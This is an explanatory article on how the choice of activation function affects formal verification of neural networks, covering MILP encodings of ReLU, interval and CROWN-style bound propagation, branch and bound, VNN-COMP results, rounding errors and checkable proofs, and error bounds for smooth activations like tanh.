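# How the choice of nonlinearity affects the formal verification of neural networks

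## What it means to verify a network, and where the nonlinearity comes in

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Testing can only check a sample of those inputs. Researchers want proofs mostly where a rare mistake would have serious consequences, as in aircraft collision avoidance or the running of a power grid. Since 2020 they have held an annual contest, VNN-COMP, to compare verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs. What a verifier can prove depends heavily on which nonlinear function the network uses between its layers.

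### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a function φ, called the activation function, to each resulting number separately. The layer's output is φ(Wx + b). Training sets W and b, while the designer picks φ. The most familiar choice is ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

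Bollig, in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), gives two tiny networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has only 1, −1 and 0 as weights, and it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, because

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The second network has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, the sort of numbers that training produces. Its output is close to the maximum for three pairs of positive inputs: it returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But for −1 and −2 it returns about 1.07, when the maximum is −1, so its accuracy on the positive pairs was no evidence of how it would behave on negative ones.

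### Posing the question

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The answer is either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set or a counterexample, an input in the set that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit and a scoring rule. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. One of the benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's state and five outputs, one for each possible advisory.

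Some requirements for a network can't be stated mathematically. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that the network would hardly be needed if someone could. Other requirements can be, such as that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network always agree with the large one it replaces.

The standard example is local robustness, the property that a network's answer does not change when an input changes by at most a given amount. For an image x0 with correct class y and a perturbation radius ε, the input set contains every image whose pixel values are each within ε of the corresponding values in x0. Each value varies independently, so this set is a box, also called an ℓ∞ ball. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. One of the VNN-COMP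 benchmarks uses these pictures with ε = 1/255, a single step on a 256-level brightness scale. Even that box can hold 3^3072 different digital images, a number with 1,466 digits.

A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Write f_y(x) for the score of the correct class and f_i(x) for the score of some wrong class i. The difference between them is the margin:

m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x).

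The answer stays y throughout the box exactly when, for every wrong class i, the minimum of m_i over the box is positive. Verifying robustness in a ten-class problem therefore means solving nine minimization problems. If any minimum is not positive, the x that attains it is a counterexample. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reverses the sign and poses the problem as a maximization, in a form that covers any linear condition on the outputs.

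### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

The usual attack, projected gradient descent, searches for the minimum margin from a random point in the box. It repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. If the margin turns negative, the attack has found a counterexample, which is enough to show that the property fails. If the margin stays positive, the property is still unproven, because the lowest margin found is only an upper bound on the true minimum and a proof needs a lower bound.

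Attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that withstood an attack of 200 steps from each of ten random starts, yet exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) produced such cases on purpose for *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right at the other points that attacks reached. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that neither 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second suite of attacks could find. A downhill search has little chance of finding such small regions of error. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network got right, inside boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2.

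Zhou and colleagues wanted these networks to test whether verifiers are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. Three well-known verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou) reported some properties with planted counterexamples as proved. The errors in the first two came from a shared software library that mishandled a particular kind of averaging layer, and its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause in Marabou remains unknown. The averaging error was in the code rather than the theory, as is usually the case when soundness fails in practice.

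Rounding is a less clear-cut problem. Many proofs assume exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision. For an input very close to the boundary of a property, the verdict can therefore depend on the software that evaluates the network. Ladner and colleagues fixed one reference program for the contest and called the result a compromise.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property. Verifiers are often complete for some activation functions but not others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team behind the verifier PyRAT claims completeness only for ReLU-based networks.

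Many useful tools are designed to be sound but are incomplete. One 2026 entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack, then computes bounds on the output, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, though it also took part in fewer benchmarks. Another entrant, SobolBox, instead estimates the range of the output from sampled points and reports a proof if that range looks safe. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

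Incomplete methods stay sound by using a relaxation. The verifier replaces the exact set of values the network can produce, which has a complicated shape, with a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the condition holds everywhere in the larger set, it holds for the network, but a failure somewhere in that set is inconclusive because the network may never produce the point where the condition fails. The larger set must be simple enough to optimize over quickly and small enough to be useful.

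### Without the nonlinearity, the problem is easy

Suppose φ is the identity, so that each layer only multiplies and adds. Two layers in a row then give

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2),

which is just another single layer. A network of any depth collapses in the same way, and every margin takes the form c·x + d for some list of numbers c and some constant d. To minimize this over a box, push each coordinate to whichever end lowers the sum. The minimum is

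c·x0 + d − ε(|c1| + |c2| + … + |cn|).

Without ReLU, the network is a single affine function, and checking it over a box of inputs around a CIFAR-10 picture takes a few thousand multiplications. If the input set is described by more complicated linear inequalities, linear programming finds the answer, and Bollig notes that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Putting ReLU back makes the problem NP-hard in the worst case.

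A purely linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, because its layers collapse into one. The nonlinear function prevents this collapse, which gives the network its expressive power.

### The families of nonlinearity

Piecewise linear functions consist of straight pieces. ReLU has two, and so does leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope below zero where ReLU is flat. Max pooling, which is common in image networks and outputs the largest of several numbers, is also piecewise linear. If we fix which piece applies at every neuron, the whole network becomes linear, and the exact methods for ReLU networks rely on this.

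Smooth activation functions are curved, so they can't be split into a finite number of linear pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−t), and tanh are S-shaped and level off at both ends. GELU multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU multiplies t by the sigmoid of t. Both look like ReLU with a rounded corner, but they dip slightly below zero when t is negative.

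In a polynomial network, the only nonlinear operations are powers or products, such as the square t². This includes networks with bilinear layers, which have no activation function and multiply two linear functions of their input element by element. In principle, one can write out the output of such a network as an explicit polynomial in the inputs, although each squaring or bilinear layer can double the polynomial's degree.

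In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, attention layers multiply linear functions of the input together and pass the products through softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. They then multiply the result by another linear function of the input. Normalization layers typically divide by a square root. Softmax poses a difficulty that ReLU and GELU do not, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.

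In practice, most verification has been done on ReLU networks. Of the 25 benchmarks in the overview by Ladner and colleagues, 21 list ReLU among their operations and four list the sigmoid. Softmax, squaring and trigonometric functions appear once each, and GELU and SiLU do not appear in the overview.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to compare these families:

f(x1, x2) = φ(x1 + x2) + φ(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

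The task is to prove an upper limit on f, the lower the better, for whatever φ one puts in.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its center μ and radius r. The new center is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, the verifier applies the function to the two ends of the interval. For other functions, the two ends may not give the right bounds. For example, t² is 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but 0 in the middle. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

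In the example, both inputs have center 0 and radius 1, and the weights are 1 and 1 for one neuron and 1 and −1 for the other, so each φ receives a value in [−2, 2]. These bounds are exact for each neuron separately. The sum u = x1 + x2 reaches 2 when both inputs are 1, and the difference v = x1 − x2 reaches 2 when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1. But u and v cannot both be 2, because x2 would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The possible pairs (u, v) form the diamond |u| + |v| ≤ 2, while the intervals allow the whole square around it, which has twice the area. Interval bounds ignore the link between the two neurons and so combine the best case of one with the best case of the other.

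If φ is the identity, the two terms add up to 2·x1, so the true maximum of f is 2. The interval method adds the upper bounds of the two terms, 2 and 2, and gets 4, so it cannot prove the true statement that f never exceeds 3.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that the exact output radius of a linear network comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values. Interval propagation takes the absolute values first, "thereby losing all relational information between variables". In the example, the product of the two matrices is (2, 0), because x2 cancels, and the radius is 2. With absolute values taken first, the product is (2, 2) and the radius is 4. The paper also shows that interval bounds loosen exponentially with depth in linear networks with random starting weights. In its example of a small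 ReLU classifier, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but the interval bound allows it to score 0.6 above.

Cutting the input set into pieces tightens the limit but takes more computation. Dividing the range of x2 into k equal strips and bounding f on each strip separately lowers the limit to 2 + 2/k, which is 3 for two strips and 2.1 for twenty. The extra computation is small when only one of two inputs is divided, but halving the range of every input of a CIFAR-10 picture would produce 2^3072 boxes.

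If φ is the identity, the verifier can multiply the matrices first, without cutting anything. x2 then cancels, and the limit of 2 follows. This doesn't work for any nonlinear φ, because φ(x1 + x2) and φ(x1 − x2) do not in general combine into a single linear expression. The verifier then has to describe φ by cases, by straight lines above and below it, or by polynomial equations, while still tying both neurons to the same x1 and x2.

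## ReLU networks: integer programming and branch and bound

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, one for each straight piece of its graph, and linear programming can check any single combination of cases. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers for ReLU networks are therefore designed to handle huge numbers of combinations at once.

### An exact encoding

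Suppose a neuron's input t lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let z be the neuron's output, and let a be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Four inequalities describe the neuron:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ t,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ t − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = t, and since z can't be negative, neither can t. When a = 0, z must be 0 and t can't be positive. So a indicates which straight piece of ReLU applies. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the inequalities allow exactly the pairs (t, z) on ReLU's graph, provided that l and u are valid bounds.

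These inequalities, the layers' linear equations, the limits of the input box and a margin to minimize together form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi accept it directly. The two cases can also be written as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Gokavarapu shows that one formulation has a solution exactly when the other does.

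A neuron needs the variable a only if its input can take either sign. If l is at least 0, the neuron always passes its input on, so z = t. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Such neurons are called stable, and a neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable. With k unstable neurons, the solver has at most 2^k combinations to check, however large the network. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are unstable on the full box. But if x1 ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5, both neurons receive inputs between 0 and 1.5, so both are stable and f = 2·x1.

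The verifier has to compute l and u before writing the encoding. Any valid bounds make the encoding exact, but loose ones slow the solver. They make some stable neurons look unstable, so those neurons receive binary variables they don't need. The solver also starts by letting the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, and this approximation gets worse as l and u move apart.

One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks isolates the effect of unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, takes an existing problem and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. It is easy to see that such rewriting is possible. A stable neuron that always passes on its input t can be replaced using the identity

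t = c + ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t),

and if c lies inside the range of t, both of the new neurons are unstable. The difficulty of a proof thus depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

### From days to seconds

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) brought exact verification to networks of practical interest with *Reluplex*, an extension of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex temporarily lets t and z violate the relation z = max(0, t) and repairs the violations one neuron at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

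The test problems were ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The first is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, using about four and a half days of computing time in total, and timed out on the other four.

These networks are now a routine test. VNN-COMP 2026 used all ten properties in 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved all 186. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems in the results of Ladner and colleagues. Better hardware accounts for some of the gain, but most of the methods described below were also developed after 2017.

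Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used the MILP encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and reported that their verifier ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact ones. To find l and u, it first computed quick interval bounds, then spent more effort on a neuron only if those bounds left its sign undecided. For one classifier of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images at ε = 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) and proved robustness for all the rest. Nobody had determined this figure exactly for an MNIST classifier before. Other researchers had trained the network to be robust, though, which tends to leave fewer unstable neurons.

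### The triangle relaxation

A MILP solver begins by dropping the requirement that a be 0 or 1 and allowing anything in between. The problem is then an ordinary linear program. To see what this does to a single neuron, note that z ≤ u·a means a ≥ z/u. Since l is negative, a larger a makes the fourth inequality stricter, so the most permissive choice is a = z/u. Putting that in and rearranging gives

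z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of ReLU's graph. Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ t, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). Gokavarapu proves that the relaxed encoding allows exactly this triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The MILP encoding therefore starts from the tightest approximation of a single neuron that linear inequalities in t and z can give.

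The upper line is furthest from ReLU at the kink. To the left of t = 0 the gap grows as t increases, and to the right it shrinks, because the line rises more slowly than ReLU does. At t = 0 the line has height

−lu/(u − l),

while ReLU is 0. For bounds of −2 and 2, the gap is 1. For −0.2 and 0.2 it is only 0.1, and for −0.1 and 2 it is about 0.095. It is always smaller than both u and −l, so a neuron that is only just unstable adds little error.

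### Carrying lines backwards: CROWN

Solving a linear program for a large image network is slow, and a verifier may have to solve thousands of them. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids solving these programs. CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below, and works from the output back to the input.

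Suppose we want a lower bound on 3·z1 − 2·z2, where z1 and z2 are outputs of the last hidden layer. CROWN replaces z1 with its lower line and z2 with its upper line. Neither replacement can increase the total, because z1 has a positive coefficient and z2 a negative one. The result is a linear expression in the inputs of those two neurons, which are linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes these functions, collects like terms and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum of the final linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to calculate.

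Collecting terms is what interval bounds fail to do. Write t1 for x1 + x2 and t2 for x1 − x2 in the two-neuron network. Both range from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each neuron is t/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in x2 cancel. The interval bound was 4 and the true maximum is 2, so this removes half of the error. In a deeper network, CROWN computes l and u for each hidden neuron with the same backward pass, starting at that neuron.

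The upper line is fixed, but the lower line can be chosen. Any line α·t with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, because it is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the upper and lower lines small. This isn't always the best choice for the property being verified. For example, suppose a network outputs ReLU(t) − t/2 for t between −2 and 2. This equals |t|/2, so its minimum is 0. With α = 0 the lower bound is the minimum of −t/2, which is −1, and with α = 1 it is the minimum of t/2, also −1. With α = 1/2 the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

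*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. This version is known as α-CROWN. Each neuron can have different slopes for different bounds, including the bounds on other hidden neurons. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a badly chosen slope only makes the bound looser, and the optimization can stop at any point without making the proof unsound.

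### Splitting on signs

In the two-neuron example, no choice of slopes can lower the bound from 3 to 2, because the error comes from the upper lines. Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases, bounding each case, and splitting again only where the bound is too weak.

Start with the sign of t1. If t1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The second is at most t2/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further work. If t1 ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs t1 exactly, and the bound becomes

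t1 + t2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. So split this case on the sign of t2. If t2 ≥ 0, f is t1 + t2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If t2 ≤ 0, f is x1 + x2, again at most 2. Three cases prove the exact limit, although the two neurons have four combinations of signs. In larger networks the saving can be enormous, because one successful bound near the top of the tree disposes of every combination below it.

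A MILP solver does much the same when it sets a to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, but it usually solves a linear program for each branch. Bound propagation takes less computation and runs well on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. Splitting complicates it, however, because each split adds a condition on the inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the remaining set is no longer a box.

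Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Beta-CROWN* by moving the condition into the expression to be bounded. Suppose we want an upper bound on 2·x1 + x2 in the half of the box where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Ignoring the condition gives 3. But in that half, −β(x1 + x2) is never negative if β is at least 0, so adding it can only raise the expression:

2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 − β(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x1, which is at most 1. This is the true maximum, reached at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Each split neuron has its own β, which the verifier tunes with gradients along with the α slopes. Here too, any nonnegative β gives a valid bound.

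The order of the splits matters a great deal. A verifier can estimate which neuron's split will improve the bound most, or it can try several candidates and compare the resulting bounds before choosing one. It can also split an input's range instead of a neuron's sign, which tends to work when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks.

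Branch and bound makes a ReLU verifier complete. Once a branch fixes the sign of every neuron's input, the network is linear on that branch, and a linear program gives the exact answer. There are finitely many sign combinations, so the search must end. This argument doesn't apply to smooth activation functions, although verifiers can still split their input ranges.

### The convex relaxation barrier

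Better bounds mean fewer splits. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how good the bounds from many fast verifiers, including CROWN, can get without splitting. These verifiers all replace each neuron's graph with a convex set, separately from the other neurons. For ReLU the smallest such set is the triangle, so a linear program with a triangle for every neuron gives the best bound that any method of this kind can reach.

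They then solved those linear programs exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The answers were not much better than those of the fast methods, and a large gap remained between what the verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Either weak verifiers or attacks that missed counterexamples could explain the gap, but the small improvement from exact solutions shows that more careful optimization within the framework would gain little.

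The same barrier applies to the two-neuron network. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1. The triangles also allow each neuron to output 1.5, for a total of 3. Without splitting, no method that treats the two neurons separately and uses only t and z can prove a limit below 3.

One way past the barrier is to look at the individual inputs of a neuron rather than only at their sum t. The following two inequalities hold everywhere in the box:

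ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2,  ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

The first holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative, and the second holds for the same reason with the sign of x2 reversed. Adding them gives f ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splits. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used inequalities of this type in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to search for the few that help.

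Another way is to relax several neurons together, as Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) did in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. In the example, the possible pairs (t1, t2) fill the diamond |t1| + |t2| ≤ 2. The ReLU outputs z1 and z2 sum to at most |t1| + |t2|, so z1 + z2 ≤ 2 is a valid constraint, even though neither neuron's triangle implies it. The computation needed to find such constraints rises steeply with the number of neurons in a group, so verifiers keep the groups small.

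MILP solvers have long used cutting planes, extra inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought them into bound propagation with GCP-CROWN, giving each cut a multiplier that works like β. A later method, BICCOS (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), derives cuts from branches that the verifier has already finished. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. Then the inequality

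a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1

rules out that combination, and only that combination, in the rest of the search. The verifier can use it even in branches that it reached by splitting on other neurons first. SDP-CROWN instead borrows from semidefinite programming to link neurons when the input set is a ball.

### What the competitions show

α,β-CROWN, which won both recent contests, combines nearly all of these methods. It uses adjustable slopes, split constraints, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, the MILP encoding with bounds from α-CROWN. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of the input set that no longer need checking and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. They told Kaulen and colleagues that this reduced both problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

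Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The final ranking was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 (95%) of the 2,699 problems in the regular track's 16 benchmarks.

The 2026 contest was larger, with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. It combines bound propagation, adjustable slopes, MILP and branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN received one penalty for a wrong answer and Vibecheck received none. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

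These percentages count a problem as solved if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Counterexamples made up 1,182 of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 results in 2026. In a benchmark of traffic-sign networks whose activations are only +1 or −1, it found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved any property. The percentages also depend on which problems people submit. Almost a third of the 2026 problems come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those and 91% of the rest.

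The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks, reported by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues. Many benchmarks use new test cases each year, so small differences between the two years mean little.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4 thousand | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
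| CORA | 575 thousand to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17 thousand to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. TLL Verify Bench has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every problem in it in 2026. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not solve that year, 190 came from five image benchmarks in which every pixel can change. One of those five uses vision transformers.

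VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the contest. Its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, the input set has at most three dimensions, one for each color. A small change in so few numbers leaves most neurons stable, so the verifier has to reason about only a small part of the network's behavior, even though it runs the whole network. PyRAT and NeuralSAT did nearly as well as α,β-CROWN, each solving 15 of the 18 problems in 2026. α,β-CROWN's perfect score shows that a verifier can process a network of this size. It is much weaker evidence that proofs about arbitrary small changes to a photograph are practical for such networks, since the 18 problems cover one network and few of its images.

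On the CIFAR-100 networks, all 3,072 input values can change at once. Although these networks are more than 30 times smaller than VGG16, the best tool solved only 80% of the problems in 2026. The networks' designers had used CROWN bounds in training, which makes a network easier to verify. But they also removed every test image that plain CROWN could verify, so the remaining problems are harder than average and the 80% isn't a verified accuracy.

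SuperSimple computes its bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN but never branches, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows how much branching contributes. Bounds alone were nearly enough on a benchmark of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Most of the ACAS Xu properties needed splits; SuperSimple proved 54 properties there, and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

Some problems remain undecided even with longer time limits. Most CIFAR-100 problems have a limit of 100 seconds. To build a harder benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the problems for one network.

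### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

A verifier that uses ordinary floating-point numbers makes a tiny rounding error in almost every operation, and a proof may depend on a margin smaller than these errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs close to the boundary of what a complete verifier could prove, and found cases in which the verifier declared a network robust although a counterexample existed.

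The same problem affected the 2025 contest. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within 0.000001 of violating the property. NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two rankings. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples under the strict rules. Because the benchmark has only 200 problems, at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. Under the tolerant rules, NNV received 19 penalties and its score on that benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

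For 2026 the organizers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted input set. If the network's output for that input fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring fairer but does not resolve the conflicting answers.

A verifier can remain sound despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed interval contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They don't extend the claim to GPUs, which the fastest tools use for most of their computation.

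A different solution is to let the verifier make rounding errors but require it to output a proof that a simple program can check. Gokavarapu describes such proofs for ReLU networks. Take the last of the three cases in the two-neuron example, where t1 ≥ 0 and t2 ≤ 0, and suppose we want to prove that f never reaches 2.5. A counterexample in this case would satisfy five inequalities at once:

x1 ≤ 1,  x2 ≤ 1,  z1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0,  z2 ≤ 0,  −z1 − z2 ≤ −2.5.

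Adding these inequalities cancels everything on the left and gives 0 ≤ −0.5. This is false, so no counterexample can exist.

In general, write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables. The certificate is a list y of multipliers, one for each constraint, with

y ≥ 0,  yᵀA = 0,  yᵀb < 0.

In the example, all five multipliers are 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, and if the constraints contain only rational numbers, the multipliers can be rational too. The checker multiplies the inequalities by them and adds the results without rounding. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers. Gokavarapu also shows that a certificate never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables, which helps keep the files small.

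A similar certificate can justify a bound instead of a contradiction. CROWN's limit of 3 comes from adding three inequalities: the two upper lines and x1 ≤ 1. Verifiers need such certificates for l and u, because the encoding is exact only if those bounds are correct. A full proof contains a certificate for every final case in the branch-and-bound tree, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set. If a hard problem produces a very large tree, the proof will also be very large.

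*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to an existing verifier. On ACAS Xu networks, the verifier produced proofs in almost all cases and took little extra time. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, though its organizers name this as a long-term goal.

Exact certificates remove the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's. To cover the deployed program as well, the proof must leave a margin larger than the rounding error the network can accumulate.

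## Sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks: bounding smooth curves

Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input in a ReLU network, the network reduces to a linear function. Fixing signs doesn't make a tanh network linear, because tanh is curved over even a very narrow range of inputs.

A MILP can only approximate a smooth curve such as tanh. We can cut the range from −2 to 2 into equal pieces, join neighboring points of the graph with straight lines, and use binary variables to select a piece. Forty pieces keep the lines within 0.001 of tanh, and 393 pieces keep them within 0.00001. To stay sound, the verifier must widen the lines into a band that contains the true curve. The solver's answer is then exact for the band but not for the network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) points out that ReLU needs no such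 approximation. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that the question of whether any algorithm could settle every property of a sigmoid network is connected to the decidability of real arithmetic with exponentials.

The leading verifiers verify smooth networks using bound propagation and branch and bound. They still need a line above and a line below the graph of each neuron's activation function, but these lines are harder to find than for ReLU, and splitting a neuron's input range never makes them exact.

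### The error of a chord

A chord is the straight line between two points of a graph. Suppose the second derivative of φ, which measures how sharply the graph bends, is never larger than M in size between l and u. Let e(t) be φ(t) minus the chord, so that e is 0 at both ends. Compare it with the parabola

p(t) = M(t − l)(u − t)/2,

which is also 0 at both ends and whose second derivative is −M. The second derivative of p − e is −M − φ″(t), which is never positive, so p − e is concave. A concave function that is 0 at both ends can't be negative in between, so e is at most p. The same argument for p + e shows that −e is at most p. The parabola peaks halfway between l and u, which gives

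|φ(t) − chord(t)| ≤ M(u − l)²/8.

The largest absolute value of the second derivative, M, is about 0.77 for tanh, 0.80 for GELU and 0.096 for the sigmoid. On an input range of width 1, the chord differs from tanh by at most 0.096. Halving the range reduces this bound to 0.024, and halving it again reduces it to 0.006.

With ReLU, by contrast, a range of width w centered on 0 gives a triangle of height w/4, so halving the width only halves the error, but splitting at 0 removes it completely. For a smooth function, the error shrinks faster as the range narrows but never reaches zero. In principle, splitting can still prove any property that holds with some margin, because enough splits will push the error below that margin, but the search may never end if the margin is zero.

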